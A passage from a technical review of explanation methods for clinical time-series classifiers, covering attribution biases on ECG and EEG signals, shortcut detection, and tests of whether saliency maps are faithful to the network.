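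The amount of computation required often decides which method is used. The gradient takes one backward pass, and integrated gradients takes about a hundred. Exact Shapley values need a prediction for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n segments, which is 8 for three segments, about a million for 20, and more than 10³⁵ for the 119 windows of a ten-minute EEG. Software therefore samples some of the combinations or merges windows into fewer segments. Using several references multiplies the computation again, which is why Papadeas and colleagues used only one at a time in their main experiments.

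### How the filling-in model changes the answer

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024), in *CausalConceptTS*, show that the replacement signal can reverse the direction of an attribution. They filled in missing segments with diffusion models, which are networks that generate realistic signals from noise. The usual approach, which they call associational, uses a model trained on recordings from both sick and healthy people:

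log₂ F(real recording) − log₂(mean F with the segment filled in by the general model)

Their own approach, which they call causal, uses one model trained only on patients with the disease and another trained only on healthy people:

log₂(mean F with a diseased segment) − log₂(mean F with a healthy segment)

In either case, a value of 1 means that the first prediction is twice the second.

The researchers applied both formulas to the same ECGs and the same network, which distinguishes ECGs showing an inferior heart attack (damage to the heart's lower wall) from normal ones with an AUC of 0.97. Both formulas gave positive values to the QRS complex in leads II, III and aVF, where a cardiologist would look for this kind of damage. For the P wave and the T wave in lead III, the associational value was negative and the causal value was positive.

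This is probably because the rest of the trace shows signs of the patient's heart attack, so the general model fills the gap with another diseased wave. The comparison then measures whether this patient's T wave is more or less typical of the disease than the generated one. Filling in a healthy wave instead measures how much the diseased shape affects the prediction, which is probably what a clinician expects the map to show.

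Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff favour the causal values partly because they agree better with the medical literature, but this agreement is evidence that the values are plausible, not that they are faithful to the classifier. They acknowledge that their method keeps the original segment boundaries, which is a problem for left bundle branch block because the disease widens the QRS complex. A healthy wave in an otherwise diseased ECG may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The method also requires a lot of computation because it generates 40 versions of each missing segment with a 200-step diffusion process.

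### Finding a few hours that reproduce the prediction

A ranking of segments does not show how many are enough to produce the prediction. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of evidence from which a model makes nearly the same prediction as from the full data. Its main dataset has 74,829 intensive-care stays. For each stay, the model receives 24 hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory results, along with short passages from radiology reports. The model also always receives chest X-ray findings and ECG measurements, which are not part of the search.

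The search starts with no hours or passages and adds one item at a time, keeping the eight best sets at each step. It scores a set m as

P(original class given m) + λ(1 − |p(all) − p(m)|) − μ × (number of items)

with λ = 1 and μ = 0.05. The middle term rewards sets that reproduce the model's probability and not just its decision. Without it, the average difference from the full prediction doubled from 0.04 to 0.08 for sets of five.

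In predicting deaths in hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.806 with all the data and 0.800 with five selected items. The table shows the average difference from the prediction made with all the data when LIME, SHAP or the search chose the items.

| Method | 1 item | 5 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.229 | 0.171 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.123 | 0.039 | 0.024 |
| Tree-of-Evidence | 0.096 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

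The search is clearly better than SHAP only for a single item, and SHAP is better for ten. Performance also fell when the researchers applied the same procedure to data from 208 other hospitals. With five items, the AUC was still 0.808, compared with 0.822 for all the data, but the average difference in probability was 0.124, three times as large.

The five selected hours can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Removing them lowered the probability of the original class by only 0.11 on average, so the remaining data often supported the same prediction. The search also sets unselected hours to zero, although the researchers trained the predictor on complete data, so the five hours may be sufficient partly because of how the network responds to zeros.

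One published example needs similar caution. For a patient at high risk of death, eight hours of measurements gave a sufficiency score of 0.840, and adding a radiology passage about fluid in the lungs lowered it to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues value the passage for its clinical context. It did not help reproduce the prediction, though a clinician could easily assume that the model had relied on it.

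Failed searches may be more informative. The search used up its budget without reaching its thresholds for 30.2% of false alarms but only 7.2% of correct alarms. Software could flag failed searches for review, and the search adds only about 13 milliseconds per patient.

### Turning measurements into traceable statements

*TreeText-CTS* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds the evidence into the predictor instead of searching for it afterwards. It summarises intensive-care measurements over periods from one to 48 hours, using nine statistics such as the minimum, the last value and the time since the last measurement. Fixed decision trees then sort each summary by a series of thresholds, and the program writes each path through a tree as a statement. One statement is that, between 16:00 and 24:00, the lowest mean arterial pressure was at most 65, the last heart rate was above 110 and the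 highest lactate was above 2.0. The program also records the period, tree and branch that produced each statement. A selector keeps at most 30 statements, and a language model trained on clinical text predicts the risk from them.

The table compares AUCs on three public datasets. The version with code numbers gives the selected branches to a small network without any text.

| Model | Death, PhysioNet 2012 | Death, MIMIC-III | Sepsis, PhysioNet 2019 |
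|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier text-based method | 0.824 | 0.839 | 0.885 |
| Decision trees alone | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.858 |
| Selected branches as code numbers | 0.853 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| TreeText-CTS | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.907 |
| Best numerical model | 0.870 | 0.854 | 0.917 |

Using readable statements sacrifices little accuracy compared with the best numerical models. For the two mortality tasks, most of the gain over the trees alone seems to come from selecting the right branches, since the code numbers do about as well as the text.

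A clinician can check every statement against the patient's chart but can't see how much each one affected the predicted risk, because the language model is itself a neural network. Even a true, traceable statement may have had no effect. Lee and colleagues also add short clinical interpretations to some statements. Another language model wrote these in advance, and they may be wrong. To measure each statement's influence, a developer could calculate Shapley values. Removing a statement would be simpler than replacing a stretch of ECG, because the training data already include sets with different numbers of statements, and the developer wouldn't have to invent a signal to fill the gap.

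## How attributions mislead on physiological signals

Researchers developed many attribution methods for photographs, and some of the formulas produce predictable errors on physiological signals. The best-measured error is assigning too much importance to tall waves.

### Why tall waves get the credit

Gradient times input (gᵢ × xᵢ) grows with the signal's height xᵢ even where the gradient gᵢ stays the same. Suppose an R peak reaches 1.5 mV and the ST segment lies 0.1 mV above the baseline. If the network is equally sensitive to both, the R peak gets 15 times as much attribution as the ST segment.

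Gradients that carry no information still produce a convincing map. If they are random and have the same average size everywhere, then

average |gᵢ × xᵢ| = |xᵢ| × average |gᵢ|

When pooled over many beats, the attribution map follows the shape of the heartbeat. Integrated gradients with a zero reference also includes the signal value xᵢ as a factor, and ε-LRP multiplies the signal by the first layer's weights. Methods that use the signal's difference from a reference behave similarly unless the reference has a QRS complex in the same place.

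The multiplication is valid in itself. For a simple weighted sum, it gives exactly what each point adds compared with a flat line, and an R peak is a large departure from a flat line. But a clinician usually wants to know why this ECG scored higher than a normal one, which also has an R peak. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) describes the same bias in images.

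Gumpfer and colleagues measured how strongly attributions from 13 gradient-based methods follow signal amplitude. Their four networks shared one convolutional design and had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. For each condition, the researchers selected test recordings that the network had correctly classified as positive, cut two heartbeats from each, and rescaled every beat to 500 points. Two cardiologists marked the region that guidelines specify. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between signal size and attribution size, and the share of positive attribution inside the marked region (coverage).

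A random map has higher coverage when the region is longer, so they also adjusted for chance:

normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage) × 100

A score of zero matches chance, and 100% means that all the positive attribution lies in the region. A negative score means that the method places less positive attribution there than chance would. For ischaemia, ε-LRP placed 4.6% on the ST segment and a random map placed 38.1% there, which gives a score of −54.0%.

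| Method | Mean correlation with amplitude | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
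| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 31.0% | −2.9% | 12.3% | 27.8% |
| GradientSHAP | 0.33 | 32.6% | −5.5% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| αβ-LRP | 0.43 | 60.8% | −6.9% | 44.5% | 93.3% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 65.8% | 0.9% | −11.2% | 6.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
| SmoothGrad × input | 0.65 | −7.6% | −33.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
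| ε-LRP | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |

Nine of the 13 methods fall below chance for at least one condition, and eight of those nine do so for ischaemia. The problem is hard to see in the bundle branch blocks because their evidence lies in the tallest part of the beat. A developer who tested methods only on right bundle branch block would choose ε-LRP, which is the worst of the 13 for ischaemia.

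Correlation with amplitude is an imperfect warning sign of a misleading attribution. Gradient times input correlates closely with amplitude but stays above chance for all four conditions, while the plain gradient hardly correlates with it and still misses the ST segment. Coverage is also imperfect because it gives a full score to a map that puts all its attribution on the R peak, even though the M shape of the whole QRS complex identifies right bundle branch block.

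### The SIGN correction

SIGN replaces the signal's height with its sign:

attributionᵢ = gᵢ × sign(xᵢ)

SIGN multiplies the gradient by the sign of the input, which is +1 above the baseline and −1 below it. The name stands for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations", according to *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, the PyPI page for a software package that implements the method. Suppose the gradient is 0.2 at the 1.5 mV R peak and 1.0 at the 0.1 mV ST segment. Gradient times input gives 0.30 and 0.10, which ranks the R peak higher, while SIGN gives 0.2 and 1.0, which ranks the ST segment higher.

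ε-LRP with SIGN is the modified method that put 63.8% of its weight on the ST segment, and all three SIGN variants stayed above chance for every condition. When Gumpfer and colleagues resampled the recordings, the worst result for ε-LRP with SIGN remained between 40.0% and 43.1%. Moving the edges of the guideline regions by ten of the 500 points made little difference to the overall pattern. Widening the regions by 20 points lifted several amplitude-driven methods above chance, but only because the region for ischaemia then took in part of the QRS complex.

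The correction has two drawbacks. SIGN values no longer add up to the change in the score, so software can't present them as shares of the prediction. They are also unstable where the signal is nearly flat around zero, because noise or baseline correction can flip their sign. With the same gradient, values of +0.01 mV and −0.01 mV get attributions of equal size and opposite sign.

The ε-LRP maps with and without SIGN explain the same network, so they can't both show where the network found most of its evidence. The study measured only plausibility, so it doesn't establish which map does so more accurately. If the ischaemia network relied on the T wave, for example, the map that a cardiologist prefers would be misleading. Some of the researchers invented SIGN, which they disclose, and they have published their code. Their results are good reason to distrust a map that marks the R peak for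 every disease, but weaker evidence that SIGN maps are right. Other network designs could also behave differently.

### Evidence that has no location

An attribution map assigns one number to each time point, which suits evidence located at a single point but not evidence such as the delay between two waves. In the mildest form of atrioventricular block, the P wave and the QRS complex can both look normal, and the only abnormality is the delay between them. If the map highlights the two waves, a reader can't tell whether the network used their shapes or the distance between them. If it highlights the flat line between them, it scores well against the guideline region, but healthy people have a shorter version of the same line, so the map doesn't show whether the network used its length.

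Software can measure the effect of a delay directly. Moving a wave later by a short time δ changes the signal at each point by about −δ times its slope there. The score therefore changes by about

−δ × (g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ)

where d₁ to dₙ are the slopes along the wave. For a delay large enough to matter clinically, it is simpler to move the P wave and run the network again. A score for atrioventricular block that rises steadily as the P wave moves earlier is good evidence that the network measures the interval. At fast heart rates this stops working, because the P wave runs into the previous T wave.

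Irregular rhythms are even harder to attribute, because the irregularity belongs to the whole sequence of beats. In atrial fibrillation, successive beats might be 0.62, 0.95, 0.71 and 1.10 seconds apart, while each QRS complex can look normal. Occlusion is a poor way to find this irregularity because it can create one. Blanking one beat out of a perfectly regular rhythm leaves a gap of twice the usual length. The network may respond to that gap, which makes the normal beat appear to be evidence against fibrillation. Comparing the predictions before and after spacing the beats evenly tests the effect of the irregularity itself. The study by Gumpfer and colleagues included no rhythm disorders, so its ranking of methods doesn't extend to them.

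Attribution maps can fail to show that a classifier relied on a missing P wave, because there is no wave to highlight. Occlusion with a flat line assigns almost no importance to the absence because it replaces a nearly flat stretch with a flat one, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero has the same problem. Even a map that highlights the stretch before the QRS complex is ambiguous, since the network may have responded to the missing wave or to the fine, irregular ripple that often takes its place in atrial fibrillation. Adding a normal P wave while leaving the ripple unchanged, and then removing the ripple, would separate the two.

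### Attribution to frequencies and sources

Much of the evidence in EEG is the frequency of a rhythm, which every cycle shows equally well. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) illustrate the problem this creates for attributions with a network they built by hand to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz, another passes those above it, and the network averages the positive part of each output. Integrated gradients marks points at regular intervals along the wave, and a reader could not work out from those marks that the network measures frequency.

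Their solution is to calculate integrated gradients after a transformation. The Fourier transform, for instance, rewrites the signal x as a list of frequency components z. The network still receives the ordinary signal, and the attribution for component k is

IGₖ = 2 × ∫₀¹ Re[(zₖ − z′ₖ) × ∂F/∂zₖ] dα

Here z′ is the transformed reference, and the integral follows the straight line from z′ to z. Fourier components are complex numbers, so the formula takes the real part, written Re. The attributions still add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the example, the new map has a single bar at 1 Hz or 4 Hz, which matches how the network works.

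Kechris and colleagues prove that, for one filter and a single wave of amplitude a, the attribution is ab/π, where b is how much the filter amplifies that frequency. Doubling the amplitude therefore doubles the attribution. Slow EEG rhythms usually have larger amplitudes than fast ones, so a reference of zero will tend to give them larger attributions.

The researchers applied the method to a network that estimates heart rate from photoplethysmography, an optical measurement of the pulse at the wrist. In one sample, where the estimate was off by 0.9 beats per minute, the map highlighted the pulse frequency and twice that frequency. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.8 beats per minute, the map highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, of the kind arm movement can produce.

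Deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the heart-rate estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. This comparison favors the frequency map because a pulse wave has most of its energy in a few frequencies. Deleting 3% of the frequencies can remove the pulse entirely, whereas deleting 3% of the time points removes only a small part of each beat. Deleting random frequencies changed the estimate by only 9 beats per minute, so the attribution ranking does find important ones. Deleting the strongest frequencies as a further baseline would show whether the ranking is better than one based on signal strength alone.

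For seizure detection, Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis, which separates a multichannel EEG into sources such as brain activity and muscle. In their example, the component with most of the epileptic activity, a spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 Hz, received most of the attribution, and the muscle components received none. A neurologist can check that result much more easily than a map over 19 channels. Across the recordings they tested, keeping only the top component changed the seizure probability by 0.07 on average, while keeping only a random component changed it by 0.44. Deleting the top component changed it by 0.18, so the other components often contained enough evidence for a similar prediction.

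The developer has to choose the transformation, and a poor choice can produce a tidy but misleading map, as Kechris and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a Fourier map would spread a brief epileptic spike over a wide band of frequencies and not show when it occurred. Independent component analysis assumes that the sources are statistically independent and mix in a constant way, which may not hold as a seizure spreads. The transformation must also be reversible.

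The most faithful attributions may also be hard to read. Few neurologists have ever read a cepstrum, a transform of the logarithm of the spectrum, but on a benchmark named Epilepsy, attributions to the cepstrum changed the prediction far more than Fourier attributions did (0.80 against 0.14 on the study's measure).

### Different networks, different explanations

Training a network starts from random numbers, so retraining it gives a different network that may be just as accurate. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based network on high-dimensional clinical time series, changing only the random start. The networks predicted death and grouped patients by severity. For the same patient, the attention weights differed substantially between versions and did not consistently highlight the same measurements at the same times.

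This is partly because attention weights can change without changing the prediction. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is equally low at 03:00 and 04:00, and the network represents both hours by the same value v. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9v + 0.1v = v, and swapping the weights also gives v. Training favours neither split. The networks in this study were LSTMs, which carry information forward from one hour to the next, so neighbouring hours often have similar internal values.

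Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for explaining clinical decisions. Their result doesn't show that every attention map is unfaithful, because the 1,000 networks may have relied on different evidence, and each map could then be right about its own network. But a hospital would install only one of these networks, and one trained from another random start could have highlighted a different hour and a different measurement, so the map tells a clinician little about the patient even if it is faithful.

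Attention seems to work better in simpler settings. *Is Attention Interpretation?* tests it on synthetic multiple-instance problems, in which the important instances are known. The weights often matched the true importance, but some networks classified accurately while attending to the wrong instances, so high accuracy does not show that the attention is correct. The paper proposes training several networks and combining their attention. The same group of networks should then make the prediction, so that the explanation describes the model in use.

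Gradients and occlusion have related problems in intensive care, where a model makes a new prediction every hour. According to *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), these methods work poorly when the target changes over time and when importance should vary smoothly. The paper recommends learned masks instead. Software searches for a pattern of weights over the signal, subject to conditions such as continuity from one hour to the next. The resulting masks look more orderly, but some of that order comes from the conditions rather than the network.

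A map could at least show how uncertain it is. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* estimates this uncertainty for critical care with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a calculation with random parts of the network switched off. A stretch that is important in every repetition deserves more confidence than one that is important in only some. But the repetitions all come from a single trained network, so their spread will probably understate the differences Yadav and Subbian found between separately trained networks.

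### Colouring the ECG

Tiny changes in the signal can also alter the explanation while leaving the prediction almost the same. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) tried to reduce this instability by changing the network's input instead of the attribution method.

The researchers trained networks to detect a dangerously long QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A long interval can lead to torsades de pointes, a life-threatening rhythm. Doctors judge the risk with a nomogram, a chart that relates the QT interval to heart rate. The researchers drew each heartbeat as a picture and, in one version, filled the area under the QT interval with colours based on the nomogram. They trained one image network on the plain pictures and an otherwise identical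 one on the coloured pictures, using 5,235 ECGs from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial. They tested both networks on people with epilepsy in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

At the first visit, 17 of the 873 participants were at risk. The coloured version had an AUC of 0.903 and the plain version 0.719. This gain is weak evidence of what a network can discover, because the risk labels come from the same nomogram as the colours. The colours also depend on heart rate, which a picture of a single beat may not show. Even with the colours, the network flagged 85 beats correctly and 983 wrongly at the default threshold.

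The study measured an explanation's stability as the cosine similarity between attributions for slightly altered copies of the same picture, where 1 is perfectly stable. It measured faithfulness by altering the areas with the highest attributions and recording the fall in the risk score. The table gives medians for the 125 at-risk beats from the first visit.

| Method | Stability, coloured | Stability, plain | Faithfulness, coloured | Faithfulness, plain |
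|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.985 | 0.800 | 0.617 | −0.116 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.921 | 0.813 | 0.620 | −0.048 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.741 | 0.575 | 0.591 | −0.146 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.739 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.014 |
| Plain gradient | 0.704 | 0.525 | 0.626 | 0.023 |
| Occlusion | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.818 | −0.630 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| LRP | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.517 | −0.190 |

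Colour improved stability for seven of the eight methods, and clearly for five. But stability does not guarantee faithfulness, since a method that always drew the same picture would also be stable. Grad-CAM's maps were almost perfectly stable, yet their faithfulness was close to zero.

The faithfulness gains come largely from higher accuracy. Faithfulness was high when a network recognised an at-risk beat and low when it missed one, and the plain network missed 102 of the 125. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, faithfulness was no longer higher with colour, and for three methods it was lower. Stability on those beats was still better with colour for most methods.

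Localisation, the share of attribution inside the QT region, did too. But the colour fill lies in that region, so a map that follows coloured pixels would score well whatever the network had learned. This resembles the amplitude bias in ordinary ECG maps. Hutchinson and colleagues propose trying an arbitrary colour scheme, which would show whether the clinical design matters. Testing an untrained network would show how much of the localisation comes from the picture alone.

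The gains in stability and localisation were almost the same at a second visit, though only seven at-risk people attended it. It is unclear whether the second visit counts as a replication, because the paper describes the participants at the two visits as largely the same people in one place and as different people in another. The study also trained only one network for each kind of picture. Given Yadav and Subbian's results, crediting the whole difference to colour would require several pairs of networks trained from different random starts.

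### Shortcuts that a map may miss

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Developers often hope to find shortcuts with saliency maps. A saliency map can reveal a shortcut that has a fixed place in the signal if the attribution method detects it.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a case in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They added static noise to the first second of one lead in some ECGs labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A network trained on these data can learn to treat the noise as a sign of hypertrophy. A faithful map would then mark the first second of that lead, and a cardiologist would see at once that something was wrong.

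Finding the problem without knowing where to look takes more work. One approach groups the attribution maps of many recordings by similarity, so that an expert can inspect any unusual group. This works for cues that always appear in the same place. For cues that move around, Pahde and colleagues instead group recordings by the importance of the network's internal features. Both approaches look for unusual behaviour, so they may miss a common shortcut. The planted ECG noise did not always appear as an outlier, and it was easier to find by examining the typical ways the network reached its prediction.

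Many real shortcuts have no fixed location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites medical-imaging networks that relied on which hospital took an X-ray or which manufacturer made an MRI scanner, and warns that people cannot see some cues. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports a shortcut in clinical speech recordings.

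Public ECG data offer similar opportunities. A 2025 competition asked teams to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. As Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, explain, the training data came from three sources:

| Source | ECGs | Values per second | Share with Chagas disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15%, Brazil | 335,621 | 400 | 1.9% |
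| SaMi-Trop, Brazil | 1,631 | 400 | 100% |
| PTB-XL, Germany | 21,779 | 500 | 0% |

Every ECG with 500 values per second is therefore negative, and a network that recognises SaMi-Trop recordings can identify about a fifth of the positive ones without learning anything about the heart. Converting all the signals to the same rate would not remove every trace of the original rate, because a recording with 400 values per second contains no frequencies above 200 Hz. This trace runs through the whole recording, so a map over time could not localise it and would probably spread the attribution over the heartbeats, where it would look plausible. A frequency map could show it more clearly.

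The competition doesn't prove that any team's network used this shortcut. The score was the share of infected patients whom the program placed in the top 5% of its ranking. The median score was 0.28 on the source used to check entries during the competition and 0.10 on another new source, where random ranking would give 0.05. A shortcut would produce a fall like this, but so would differences in the patients or in the severity of their disease. Reyna and colleagues made equipment cues less useful in two of the three hidden sources by adding noise, imitating the filters of different ECG machines and varying the sampling rate.

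Amplitude bias can also hide a shortcut. If the gradients are equal, gradient times input gives mains hum of 0.02 mV one seventy-fifth of the attribution per point that it gives an R peak of 1.5 mV. The map would show a reassuring QRS complex even if the hum, added up over the whole recording, decided the result. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that when every method marks a region outside the guidelines, their procedure can't distinguish a shortcut in the network from a bias that the methods share. They also examined only correct positive predictions, so they would miss a network that recognises healthy people by their equipment.

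A developer who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue can learn more by changing the cue than by producing another attribution map. Software can add the ward's hum to recordings from healthy people, or pass one hospital's ECGs through another hospital's filter, and compare the scores before and after. If adding the hum raises the scores, the network relies on it, even if the map highlighted something else. The developer can then remove the affected recordings and retrain, penalise the network for using the cue, or suppress the internal features that represent it. Pahde and colleagues warn that suppression can also damage valid features that overlap with the cue, so the revised network needs a new accuracy test, preferably on recordings from a hospital that supplied no training data.

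## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithfulness test changes the network or the signal, then measures whether the explanation and the prediction respond as they should. None of the tests below needs a clinician. A team should start with the one that takes the least effort, because a method that fails that test needs no further testing.

### Randomising the network's weights

The easiest test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same recording and compares it with the original. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that barely changes depended on the signal rather than on what the network learned. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) as evidence that some methods produce maps that look attractive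 to experts but do not depend on the model.

The comparison should use the absolute value of each attribution. With random weights, gradient times input still gives tall waves large attributions, but with arbitrary signs, so the correlation between two signed maps could be near zero even though both highlight the same R peaks.

The test also works for retrieved cases. If a prototype model with random weights still finds neighbours that look convincing, the resemblance depends little on what the network learned about the disease.

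Passing is weak evidence, because a program that drew a new random map each time would pass too.

### Deleting and keeping segments

The next test checks whether the highlighted segments affect the prediction. In a hypothetical example, a network gives a 30-second EEG a seizure score of 0.90, and the team divides the recording into ten three-second segments. The team ranks the segments by attribution, replaces the top one, two or three with a neutral signal, and runs the network again. It then keeps only the top segments and replaces the rest. As a control, it repeats both steps with randomly chosen segments and averages the results over many draws.

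| Number of segments | Delete top-ranked | Delete random | Keep only top-ranked | Keep only random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Deleting the two top-ranked segments lowers the classifier's score by 0.55. Researchers call this drop "comprehensiveness", and a larger drop suggests a more faithful explanation. Deleting two random segments lowers the score by 0.12, so the ranking accounts for the other 0.43. Without this comparison, the drop of 0.55 would be hard to interpret, because a network that broke down whenever any two segments were missing would show the same drop.

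Keeping only the top two segments gives 0.80, which is 0.10 below the full score. This shortfall is called sufficiency, and smaller is better. Keeping two random segments gives a sufficiency of 0.65. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The combined score is 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.50 for the ranking and 0.12 × 0.35 = 0.04 for the random control.

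The two measures can disagree. If the recording contains several discharges, deleting the top segment may hardly lower the score, even though that segment alone would produce a high score. The five hours that Tree-of-Evidence selected showed the same pattern. If deleting a segment lowers the score sharply but the segment alone scores poorly, the score depends on the segment combined with something else, such as the background activity it stands out from.

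Ten segments form only 45 pairs, so the team can delete every pair in turn. A random ranking has a 1 in 45 chance of placing the pair whose deletion lowers the score most in its top two positions. For longer recordings, the team has to sample pairs. It should also report the share of recordings in which the top segments did no better than random ones, because a good average can hide many failures.

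A tougher control is to delete the segments with the largest amplitude. If that lowers the score as much as deleting the segments the attribution method ranks highest, the test gives no reason to prefer the method to simply ranking segments by amplitude.

### Signals the network has never seen

Deleting segments creates an artificial signal, and the network's score may change because the signal is unusual, not just because information was removed. The random control corrects for part of this error, since random deletions are artificial too. But if the top-ranked segments contain the R peaks, deleting them gives an ECG with missing beats, while many random deletions only flatten quiet stretches. Deleting the top-ranked segments may then lower the score more because the resulting ECG looks more unusual.

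Turbé and colleagues dealt with this by training their networks on damaged signals. In each batch, they replaced up to 80% of the time points with random noise, in blocks of one to seven points, and used the same kind of noise in the deletion test. They conclude that a fall in the score can't be due to unfamiliar signals. That is slightly too strong, because the noise fell at random positions in training but falls on the points that matter most in the test. The approach also only tests explanations of a network trained this way, so a hospital would have to install that network for the result to apply.

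Another test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the top-ranked segments from every training and test recording, trains a new network and measures how far its accuracy falls. Retraining prevents the altered signals from being unfamiliar to the network, but the new network may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose a heart attack changes both the ST segment and the T wave, and the original network uses only the ST segment. A faithful map marks the ST segment. When that segment is deleted, the new network learns to use the T wave and is about as accurate as before, so the test would count against a correct map. ROAR therefore measures whether the rest of the recording contains the same information, which is useful for studying a disease but doesn't show what the original network used.

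Retraining on masked signals can also inflate accuracy. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) kept the top-ranked points of sleep EEGs, set the rest to zero and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell sharply once the networks received the whole signal. Pandey and colleagues attribute the drop to segments that count against the correct sleep stage. But the attributions explain the class that the first network predicted, so the positions of the zeros may reveal that prediction to the new network, which could account for part of the drop. A team can check by training a network on the positions alone. If that network beats chance, the retraining scores are too high.

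### Planting a known pattern

Synthetic signals avoid some of these problems because researchers decide where to put the evidence. Turbé and colleagues generated signals with six channels of 500 points, each containing a slow wave. They added a faster wave, 100 points long, at a random position in each of two channels. The class depends on whether the two fast frequencies add up to at least 60, so the network has to measure both. Some of the other channels contain square waves as decoys.

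The team can then score how well a map ranks the planted points above the rest. A common measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the share of planted points for a random one. Each of the two fast waves covers a fifth of the series, so together, allowing for overlap, they cover about 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time points. A random map should therefore score about 0.36. Pandey and colleagues used the same design, and their random map scored 0.35.

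The test assumes that the network uses the whole planted pattern and nothing else. Turbé and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for the same assumption. A network might need only half of a wave to measure its frequency, in which case a faithful map would mark only that half and score lower. Before scoring any maps, the team should remove the waves and confirm that accuracy falls to chance. The team can then shorten the waves gradually to find how much of each one the network needs.

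For a clinical classifier, a more realistic version inserts the pattern into real recordings, for example by adding a spike at random times to normal EEGs. The spike should be no taller than the background, or a map that follows amplitude will highlight it even if the network ignores it. A low-amplitude pattern is also worth adding, because many methods missed the low ST segment in the study by Gumpfer and colleagues.

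### Repeating over seeds and small shifts

LIME and most Shapley estimates use random samples, so the team should first rerun the explanation on the same network. If the top segments change, the method needs more samples. The team should then retrain the network from several random starts, as Yadav and Subbian did, and compare the maps.

The team should also shift the recording slightly, realign the maps and compare them. For a window-based classifier, the shift has to be a fraction of the stride, because a shift of one full stride reproduces the same windows except at the ends. If the recording's score changes too, the classifier is sensitive to where the windows start. If the score stays the same but the highlighted stretch moves, the explanation is at fault.

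Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) report several such repeats for intensive-care data in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the classifier's internal activity into a set of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. In their version, each of the 1,280 patterns involves a few measurements over limited periods, and a selector picks the patterns that matter for each patient's prediction.

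When they retrained only the selector, the sets of 64 patterns it chose for a patient had an average overlap of 0.71 (shared patterns divided by all distinct patterns across the two sets), so about 53 of the 64 were the same. When they retrained the dictionary as well, 77% of matched patterns shared at least two of their three main measurements, compared with 1.2% by chance. Randomly dropping 5% of a patient's measurements gave overlaps between 0.84 and 0.90. These results are good, but the predictive network stayed the same throughout, so they don't test for the instability that Yadav and Subbian found.

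### Testing an evidence trail

The additive part of an evidence trail passes a deletion test automatically. With equal weights, leaving out the highest-scoring window always lowers the average unless all the scores are equal, so the test can only detect software errors. The test does avoid the need for an artificial signal, because the program can average the remaining windows.

The retrieval part needs tests of its own. In a system like RAxSS, the team should first check whether the similarity-based weights differ enough to matter. A convenient measure is the effective number of windows:

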